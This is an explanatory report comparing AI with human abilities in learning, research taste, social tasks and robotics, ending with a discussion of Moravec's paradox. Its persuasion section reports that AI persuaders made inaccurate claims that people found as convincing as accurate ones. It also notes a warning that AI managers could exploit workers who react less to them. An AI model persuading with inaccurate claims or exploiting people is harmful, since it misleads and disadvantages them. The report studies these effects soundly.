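ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two ways, and the difference in scores suggests how much this matters. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it also kept its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed the record when it grew too long. At high reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with notes alone and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

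So the same model can look like a poor learner or an excellent one depending on what it keeps. Astra took careful notes, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans, but it still lost something it needed. Better software for preserving a model's reasoning could therefore close much of this gap without changing the model, at least within a single game.

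The comparison between AI and people is less clear on longer tasks. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time, a role-playing game that takes a person dozens of hours. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that it took about 112,000 steps. Finishing such a long game requires some way to keep track of progress, but a ten-year-old can also finish it.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 936 AI agents worked as scientists for twelve weeks. They posted studies to a shared server, reviewed one another's work and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files supporting them. In the first of the 35 laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

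The agents could evidently build on a written record for weeks. People do that too, but they also learn a great deal that they never write down, such as whom a grant manager should phone for an exception. None of these experiments compares an AI with a person after a month in the same job. People probably do still have a lead, but this evidence doesn't show how large it is or how fast it is shrinking.

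### Choosing worthwhile research questions

Mathematicians decided long ago that their famous problems matter, so whoever solves one doesn't have to judge that. But most researchers have to pick their own questions, and a poor choice can waste years.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports the largest test of AI's ideas. The study invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had derived from their papers, and 6,749 scientists rated the ideas for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and whether they would adopt them. Models that answered without reasoning first tended to produce the same few ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. But no model proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that a suspected effect doesn't exist, unless prompted. Human scientists more freely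 propose null hypotheses, which are often worth testing.

These ratings are an imperfect guide to which ideas are good. The scientists favored ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. An unfamiliar idea that would have proved fruitful could easily have scored badly.

Judging ideas may be easier for AI to learn than coming up with them. Leading models agreed only weakly with the experts about which ideas were good. But a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. This is a modest standard, because reviewers often disagree with one another. The result still suggests that AI can learn part of scientific taste from enough examples, and that people could quickly lose this part of their lead once a developer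 collects those examples.

Maier reports that the 936 agents in the society checked work reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas. However, people had chosen the agents' research topics, and most of the studies were experiments on small language models, a field in which human researchers might not have found many new ideas in twelve weeks either.

Scientists' habits suggest that they still trust themselves more with the final choice of research question. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. The study shows what scientists delegate,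 which may lag behind what AI can do. All three researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

No published score tracks AI's progress in choosing research directions the way ARC-AGI-3 tracks its progress in learning, so the speed of change is unknown. METR's test of designing AI evaluations, on which models still score zero, doesn't show this either. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it describes a system that works under human supervision, so reaching that goal wouldn't show whether AI can choose research directions better than people.

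## How does AI compare with people in social tasks?

AI already does as well as most people or better in short written conversations with strangers, although many people believe social skill will be one of the last things AI surpasses humans in. People still seem somewhat better at sounding natural aloud and reading body language. There is little evidence about whether people or AI do better in relationships that last for months.

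### Passing as human

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 five-minute games with 284 students and online workers. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, so not all of them were guessing. In a later round of 15-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time.

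However, Jones and Bergen told the models to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be worse at working out how to do so. The human players got no such instructions, which may partly explain why a machine could seem more human than they did.

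A newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, needed less help. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave it the same game description as human players and had it write its own instructions. They ran the games in Finnish, expecting the model to struggle in a language with much less training text than English, and let each game last 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 picked the model instead, and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

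The Finnish judges often treated colloquial language as a sign of a human, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. So passing depends on what judges expect of machines as well as on the machine's social skill. Judges may also learn. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) reports an earlier test without a time limit in which only one participant mistook the model for a person, but the model was the much older GPT-4.

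### Persuasion

Persuasion is a more practical test of social skill, because it has to change what someone thinks or does. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about the other person, it succeeded 64.4% of the time, and its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human persuader without such information.

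The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat.

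| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They picked the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

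AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

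This advantage may shrink in speech, since 294 words take about two minutes to say. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI changed people's views by voice, but only 24 people took part in that condition, and it had no human persuader for comparison. Even if AI only ties with champion debaters, it is still more persuasive than nearly everyone.

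In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years, though typing may not have suited them as well as talking.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. One conversation with an AI is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long. Regular conversations might, but these experiments didn't test that.

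### Emotions, beliefs and empathy

AI also does well on written tests of emotional intelligence. One question asks whether a man whose new colleagues aren't particularly friendly should concentrate on his work, make an effort to talk to them, see his friends outside work, or leave the job. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five such tests to six models, which averaged 81%. The human average of 56% came from the tests' original studies, whose participants were mostly students and online workers.

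These tests measure whether someone knows the recommended response, but a person who knows it can still lose their temper. AI may show a similar gap between having knowledge and using it. *DialToM* (2026) describes earlier benchmarks in which leading models could identify what a character believed or wanted but often failed to use that information to predict the character's behavior.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reports that GPT-4 largely outperformed people on a set of theory-of-mind tasks in a study by Strachan and colleagues. But *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that Strachan's team traced one apparent AI advantage to a tendency to favor a particular answer. Prunty and colleagues, who built the workplace profiles, add that models may have seen similar puzzles in training.

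Models' failures on social tests can also be misleading. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that much of the gap between models and people on some tests disappears when the model gets a reliable record of what happened in the story. In those cases, the models failed more because they lost track of events than because they misunderstood the characters.

People often rate AI's written replies as more empathetic than professionals' replies, though these ratings don't show that the AI feels anything. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which raters preferred ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum over doctors' answers, for both quality and empathy. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment also found AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.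 They rated it higher on nearly everything else too, so these ratings may partly reflect a good overall impression.

There is much less evidence on negotiation. Besides persuading, a negotiator has to guess what the other side will accept and decide what to give up in return. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from tests of strategic behavior that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that larger models and more reasoning don't reliably help. Poor coordination would be a handicap in bargaining, but this finding doesn't compare models with human negotiators. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested.

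### Voices, faces and bodies

AI did much worse at passing as human when it had to speak. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, had 397 people listen to short recorded conversations and say whether one of the speakers was a person or a machine. Listeners judged the nine voice systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems came close to people in logic and in remembering what had been said, but they sounded less human because of their mechanical intonation, weak emotional expression and lack of "ums" and breaths.

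The gap in ordinary conversation was probably larger, because Li and colleagues removed many human conversations with interruptions, which most systems couldn't imitate. But they finished collecting these judgments in September 2025, so newer voice systems may do much better.

Girard and colleagues tested a separate skill, reading other people's behavior. Their test used 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half the pairs already knew each other, and viewers had to identify which pairs did.

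| | Transcript | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of about 30 people | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best of 26 models | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

People aren't very good at telling whether a pair are friends or strangers, a task where guessing would score 50%. The best model did better than the average person, even with video. People did better when they could see the pair as well as hear them, but the strongest models did not. The best video model also leaned heavily toward answering "strangers," recognizing 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the friends. It was the best of many models, most of which did little better than chance.

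People had a clearer lead in *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026), a test of predicting from video who was about to interact with a robot. The human participants used cues such as where someone was looking and whether their hands were full. They averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while two small models that can run on a robot scored 0.40 to 0.44. However, only four people took part.

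Training may close some of this gap. *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could detect signals such as hesitation and skepticism. Small models that the researchers had trained for the task beat leading general-purpose models on video and matched them on audio. Most of the researchers work for a company that develops this technology. Even trained human raters often disagreed, especially about whether someone looked interested, so some of these questions may have no clear human standard for AI to reach.

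### Sounding natural and doing the job

An AI can do a social job well even if it is worse at sounding human. In a field experiment, a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

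Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report that the extra hires were no less productive. They think the AI did better because it covered the relevant topics more consistently while still responding to what each applicant said. Human interviewers vary in what they ask, and some miss things that matter for the hiring decision.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports drawbacks to the AI interviewer: applicants found it significantly less natural, technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its notes. Its task was also fairly structured, since an interviewer doesn't have to calm an angry colleague or work with the applicant for years afterward.

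### Trust, management and accountability

People may trust AI too readily at first. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser. In one comparison, participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. In other experiments, some participants had an AI that always argued for the wrong answer. Those who received feedback learned to distrust it and followed it only 21% of the time. Without feedback, participants followed it 48% of the time, no less than they followed an AI that had always been right.

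Five conversations can't show whether an AI can build the kind of trust that a good doctor or colleague earns over months by remembering what matters to someone and keeping promises when it is inconvenient. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, more than one in three UK citizens have already used AI for company or emotional support, but that figure doesn't show how well the AI supports them compared with a friend.

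Experiments on AI managers are mostly short as well. In a small trial described in the BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?*, an AI manager got 44% of employees to plan their workdays in advance, and a human manager got 45%. The two together got 72%, which suggests that they were useful in different ways, if a larger trial finds the same result.

Coordinating a whole project is harder for AI. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tested managers based on GPT-5 on 20 simulated projects with human and AI workers. The AI managers struggled to reach the projects' goals on time while following the rules. Newer models would probably do better, but the simulations left out some difficulties of managing real people, such as workers who resent one another or threaten to quit.

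Workers may put up with more from an AI manager than from a person. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) put 382 workers under human, AI or mixed management. The AI gave lower performance ratings and cut pay by 40%, but the workers' motivation and sense of fairness didn't fall. They also reacted less emotionally to a bad rating from an AI. Dong and colleagues warn that this weaker reaction could allow "silent exploitation," because workers' anger normally limits how badly a manager can treat them.

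A manager also has to answer for decisions. An AI can explain why it dismissed someone, perhaps more patiently than a person would, but it can't lose its job or reputation if the decision was unfair, so somebody else has to take responsibility. This limit comes more from law and institutions than from AI's abilities, and better models alone won't remove it.

### Ability and preference

People may want a human even when AI performs just as well. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants by changing only who they thought had written the replies to their emotional experiences. AI wrote all the replies, but participants who believed a person had written them rated them as more empathetic and supportive than participants who knew they came from AI. The difference was mainly in replies that expressed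 shared feeling and care.

The replies were the same, so better writing can't remove this penalty. If people are comforted partly because another person gave them time and attention, an AI can't provide that, however skilled it becomes. In that case, priests and counselors are harder to replace than we would expect from AI's results on empathy tests.

The penalty doesn't apply to every social task. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. In the interview experiment, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, perhaps because it was more convenient. They knew they were choosing an AI, since the agent disclosed this at the start of each interview, according to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*.

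People's stated preferences can also differ from their reactions. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which online workers performed about as well under AI managers as under human ones, and felt about as motivated and fairly treated. Yet in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. This may be because people feel that having an algorithm as a boss lowers their status by marking their work as simple.

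So a preference for humans will probably protect some jobs for longer than ability does, especially jobs where the human relationship is a large part of what people pay for. A patient may want a nurse who cares whether they recover, and a defendant may want a judge who has to answer for the sentence. Preference gives much less protection to recruiters, fundraisers and customer-service staff, because their employers usually decide whether a person or an AI does the talking. It also protects jobs only if people know whether they are dealing with a human, and in text they often can't tell.

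## What can robots do now, and what still defeats them?

Self-driving cars now crash less often than the average driver in several US cities, and robots can outrun the fastest human sprinters, but no robot can reliably do a household's laundry. Progress has been very uneven across driving, walking and running, repetitive handling of objects in controlled places, and varied handling of objects in homes and outdoors.

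### Driving

The clearest case of AI surpassing people at a physical task is Waymo's driverless taxi service. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

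More recent figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over that distance, while its cars had about 3. The company did this analysis itself, but its overall figure of 82% fewer injury crashes is almost the same as the 81% in the IIHS study. The two analyses' results differ more for individual cities, partly because the table compares different kinds of crash.

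| City | All police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which may explain some of the gap in San Francisco. The IIHS figure for Austin comes from a small sample.

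The human baseline is everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers, so these results don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful professional driver. The comparisons also leave out freeways, and driverless services have mostly operated in places with good weather. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took a long time to reach this crossover.

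People still help the cars from a distance. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drive over four million miles a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, or one hour of an assistant's time for about every 340 miles. A taxi driver averaging 20 miles per hour would need 17 hours to cover that distance. So Waymo has replaced most of the driving labor, though these figures don't show how often a car sends a request for help.

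Remote assistants advise cars in confusing situations but don't steer them. Only a US-based response team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Every company that answered a US Senate inquiry claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026), which ran the inquiry, says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. If a car can follow bad advice, remote help can cause errors as well as prevent them.

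### Walking and running

In August 2026, 666 teams brought 2,056 robots to the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to People's Daily's *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape. One robot at the Games, Tiangong Ultra, beat the human world record in three races.

| Distance | Tiangong Ultra | Human world record |
|---|---|---|
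| 100 meters | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 meters | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 meters | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |

The winning time for 100 meters in 2025 was more than 20 seconds. In People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), an engineer at the center that developed the robot credits stronger joints, better batteries, lighter materials and better control software. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives a similar account in a discussion published by AIhub (2026). He adds that most modern humanoids learn to walk in simulation, whereas earlier ones used hand-written controllers.

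Engineers can also redesign a robot's body for a race. DW reports that the developers of Lightning, another humanoid, lengthened its legs by 10 centimeters before the Games.

Speed on a flat track was a poor guide to control. Robots slammed into a thick mat after the finish line because they couldn't brake in time, and Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reports that some collapsed as soon as the starting pistol fired. When the organizers added obstacles to the 400 meters, the winner took 4 minutes 11 seconds (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). That is more than six times the best flat time, and the obstacle races were exempt from the rule that robots in the sporting events had to act without human control.

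Sports with opponents are harder still. At RoboCup, a robot soccer contest, the trustees play against the robots each year. Biswas says the match used to be trivial for the humans and is now "getting less easy."

### Repetitive handling in factories and warehouses

Robot arms bolted to the floor have repeated the same factory tasks with great precision for decades. Companies are now trying humanoid robots on jobs that vary a little or involve walking.

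Digit, from the American company Agility Robotics, has the longest working record. According to company figures cited in Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites and moved over 100,000 plastic boxes at one warehouse near Atlanta, with about 98% accuracy. If that means 98% of the boxes went to the right place, the robots misplaced about 2,000, and someone probably had to correct those errors.

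At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot called Figure 02 loaded more than 90,000 parts over 11 months, running for about 1,250 hours in total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is about one part every 50 seconds, for perhaps five or six hours per working day. These totals don't show how often a person had to step in or how fast a person would have done the same job.

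In a contest at the Games, the winning team's robot installed 18 screws in five minutes without human help, or about one every 17 seconds. A practiced worker with a power screwdriver could probably go several times faster.

Sales of humanoid robots are growing much faster than the evidence that they do useful work. Modern Robotics cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Most went to factories, research labs and schools or universities, and the total includes robots bought for experiments as well as those that work shifts.

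### Varied handling in homes and outdoors

Results are much worse when the objects, the place and the order of steps all change. The BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark uses household activities that people said they wanted robots to do. In its 2025 contest, the best team's system completed 12.4% of tasks in full and about 26% of the required subgoals. Stanford HAI's summary calls these "real household tasks" and compares the result with RLBench, where robots succeed 89.4% of the time. Both benchmarks are simulated, but RLBench's tasks are much shorter, such as stacking objects. The contest is about a year old, so today's best systems may do better.

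The Games included a more realistic test at a working fire station. Each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, shut three valves, and find an extinguisher and put out a fire. Only 3 of the 12 teams that competed on the first day finished (Sun, 2026, *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*). One of the teams that finished was slower than human firefighters and needed two attempts to aim the extinguisher. Rain and changing light interfered with several robots' vision. The Tiangong team, whose robot won the sprint ten days later, completed only one of the three tasks.

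Trials of robots in homes have barely begun. The robotics company 1X opened a waiting list for its $20,000 NEO robot, with US deliveries due in 2026. Modern Robotics found no confirmed delivery to a customer by November 30. NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an October article in *MIT Technology Review*. No robot can reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing, according to the roboticist Wai-keung Fung in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

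There is even less public evidence about building work. The closest example is an autonomous wheel loader that scoops material into a dump truck in Utah, using a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The job is commercial, but scooping loose material allows much larger errors than plumbing or wiring.

### Why demonstration videos mislead

Many videos seem to show robots doing far more than this. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts. A robot that succeeds one time in 20 has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 filmed attempts, and a clip of that success would look the same as one of a robot that never fails.

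Developers can also arrange the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't handle, or cut out pauses and mistakes. Some speed up the footage. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) labels its wheel-loader clip as double speed, but a viewer who misses the label will overestimate how fast the machine works. The page also states that the loader has no operator inside it, but someone could still be supervising it remotely.

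Hidden remote control, or teleoperation, is the most misleading of these tricks. It shows that the robot's body can do a task, but not that its software can. The operator supplies the perception, planning and corrections, which are often the hardest parts.

Public contests are harder to fake because the audience also sees the failures. But at the Games, teams could control their robots remotely in the practical events for half the credit, so a medal in those events doesn't prove that a robot worked alone. Fung suggests asking instead whether the robot can handle an unfamiliar object, whether it notices and fixes its own mistakes, and how long it works before someone has to step in.

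### Hands, touch and soft materials

Some of the remaining obstacles are in the robot's body, so better AI alone won't remove them. A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can move) and about 17,000 touch sensors. Newman notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, so they already match human hands on that measure. But they lack the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability.

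At the Games, the robot hand OmniHand won seven of the eight gold medals for dexterity, where tasks included picking up beans with tweezers, although it has only 16 degrees of freedom. Another team's hand weighs 370 grams and can support 50 kilograms, according to its maker. Engineers can evidently build a hand that is light, strong or nimble enough for particular jobs, and extra joints aren't always the best way to do it.

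Touch is further behind. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but Newman reports that none survive heavy use. The sensing surface has to rub against objects thousands of times a day, and robot skin doesn't heal. Cameras can partly compensate by showing that a piece of fruit is being squashed. The Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming* calls this an imperfect substitute, and a camera can't help when the hand blocks its view.

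Soft materials make both problems worse. A box keeps its shape when a robot lifts it, so the robot can plan the whole movement in advance. When a robot lifts one corner of a T-shirt, the rest of the shirt moves, and a sleeve may end up hidden underneath. Fung points out that people feel the fabric slip and adjust their grip almost automatically. Physical Intelligence's customers ran into similar trouble with an inside-out garment and an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop.

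### Recovering from surprises

A robot must also notice when its plan has stopped working and make a new one. Newman's examples include a stuck bolt and a child darting into the kitchen. At the Games, an engineer from the robot maker Unitree listed interrupted movements, misidentified targets and failed grasps as typical problems.

Engineers can program responses to problems they anticipate. The team with the slow firefighting robot programmed it to try the extinguisher up to three times and to stop once it detected white smoke. That worked, but far more can go wrong in a home than anyone could list. Learned models can respond more flexibly, but according to Newsroom America's summary, they are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data.

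A robot's performance also depends on where its model runs. Most of Physical Intelligence's example deployments send data to a model in a remote data center, and some had trouble with their network connections. A delay that hardly matters in a chatbot conversation could keep a robot from tightening its grip on a slipping glass in time.

### Power, strength, cost and safety

A factory arm gets its power from the wall, but a humanoid has to carry a battery. A larger battery lasts longer, but the joints need more power to move the extra weight. Robots can swap batteries instead, and the Chinese company UBTech sells a humanoid that changes its own. Lifting heavy loads takes strong motors, while hands need small, precise ones, so a single robot has to combine very different motors. Wheels make many of these problems easier, because a wheeled base can carry more weight and is less likely to fall,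 but a wheeled robot can't step over clutter and usually can't climb stairs. Biswas thinks humanoids are rarely the best choice for any job today.

Price is no longer the main barrier to buying a humanoid, since Unitree sells one for $4,900, but getting useful work from a humanoid can still be expensive. Digit costs about $200,000. In a hypothetical case where it lasts five years and works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, the purchase price comes to $10 an hour, or $20 for as much work as a person does in an hour. If someone earning $30 an hour also has to help the robot for ten minutes of every hour it runs, the total reaches $30, the same as paying that person to do the job. The number of interventions can therefore matter as much as the price of the machine.

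Humanoid robots are hard to make safe around people, partly because they must constantly work to stay balanced. Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone nearby. The strong joints that make a robot useful also make its mistakes more dangerous. Robots also need the judgment to recognize and avoid hazards. On a benchmark with electrical, fire and human hazards, the best system in Stanford HAI's report completed 64% of tasks safely. That system used GPT-4o, which is now very old, so newer models may recognize hazards much better.

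### The dispute over timelines

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability that year. Elon Musk has predicted that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could become the biggest product ever made and could go on sale to the public by the end of 2027. According to Newsroom America's summary, such forecasts assume that the advances behind chatbots can also give robots humanlike movement.

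Some evidence supports this optimism. Robots' sprint times more than halved in a year, and general-purpose models can shorten the time needed to teach a robot a new job. Almond, a small robotics company, spent four days adapting Physical Intelligence's model until its robot could smooth the edges of metal or plastic spacers, though the announcement gives no success rate.

Huang's prediction has almost certainly failed. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, robots have passed people at running, but their results in homes and in the firefighting contest are far below human level. Musk's deadline for selling a useful household robot is the end of 2027. In January he said that only some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories, so Tesla would have to go from that to working in unfamiliar homes in under two years.

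Skeptics think humanoid robots have a more basic problem than missed deadlines. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said in January that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. He argues that the methods that succeeded with language don't work for robotics. His first claim is too strong if taken literally, because customers already use the humanoid robot Digit to move boxes, but it is much more convincing as a claim about general-purpose robots.

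Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics argues that it is easy to make a robot look like a person and far harder to make it move like one. He expects it will be ten years before robots do useful work in homes. Hurst knows the practical difficulties well, but his company sells to businesses, so it would lose little if home robots took a long time to arrive.

Running is weak evidence against him, because a track contains few surprises. Results for varied handling that could be compared from year to year would be more informative, but the Games don't provide them yet. The 2025 contest used model rooms for its practical events, and the organizers moved the firefighting to a real station in 2026, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the robots improved. Driving is a rough precedent for a slow timeline. Waymo took 11 years from the start of the project to launch a public driverless service in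 one city, even though a car only has to avoid objects and doesn't have to handle them.

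## Is Moravec's paradox true?

Moravec's paradox is probably false if it is taken as a general rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. Within a single field, AI tends to get the same problems wrong as people do. The narrower claim that seeing and handling objects are much harder to automate than their ease for people suggests has held up better, although the evolutionary explanation for it has gaps.

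### Moravec's argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could already play checkers at an adult level, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes the experience behind this claim. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. When researchers attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that language models can solve gold-medal olympiad problems but still can't write down the answer with a pencil.

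Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain evolved to be very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought people were not very good at it. They hadn't noticed because they could only compare themselves with one another until computers arrived. Seeing feels easy because everyone does it well and most of the work is unconscious. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, summarized the lesson as "easy things are hard," according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

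Moravec also estimated how much computing each skill needs. His calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second, ten times his 1988 estimate. A person doing arithmetic, by contrast, performs less than one instruction per second. In 1991, he judged ordinary computers to be a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

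Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain works like the retina, but the figure still looks reasonable. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the brain performs between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations per second, similar to a single Nvidia H100 chip. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach his figure in the 2020s. If computing power had been the only obstacle, robots should be close to doing the laundry by now.

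Robotics developers have trained their models with far less computing power than is available. In data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI found that the largest robot manipulation models typically took about 1% as much computing to train as leading models in other fields. Those leading models learn much besides reasoning, but the enormous amount of computing used to train them fits poorly with the idea that reasoning needs little.

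### Which skills evolution improved most

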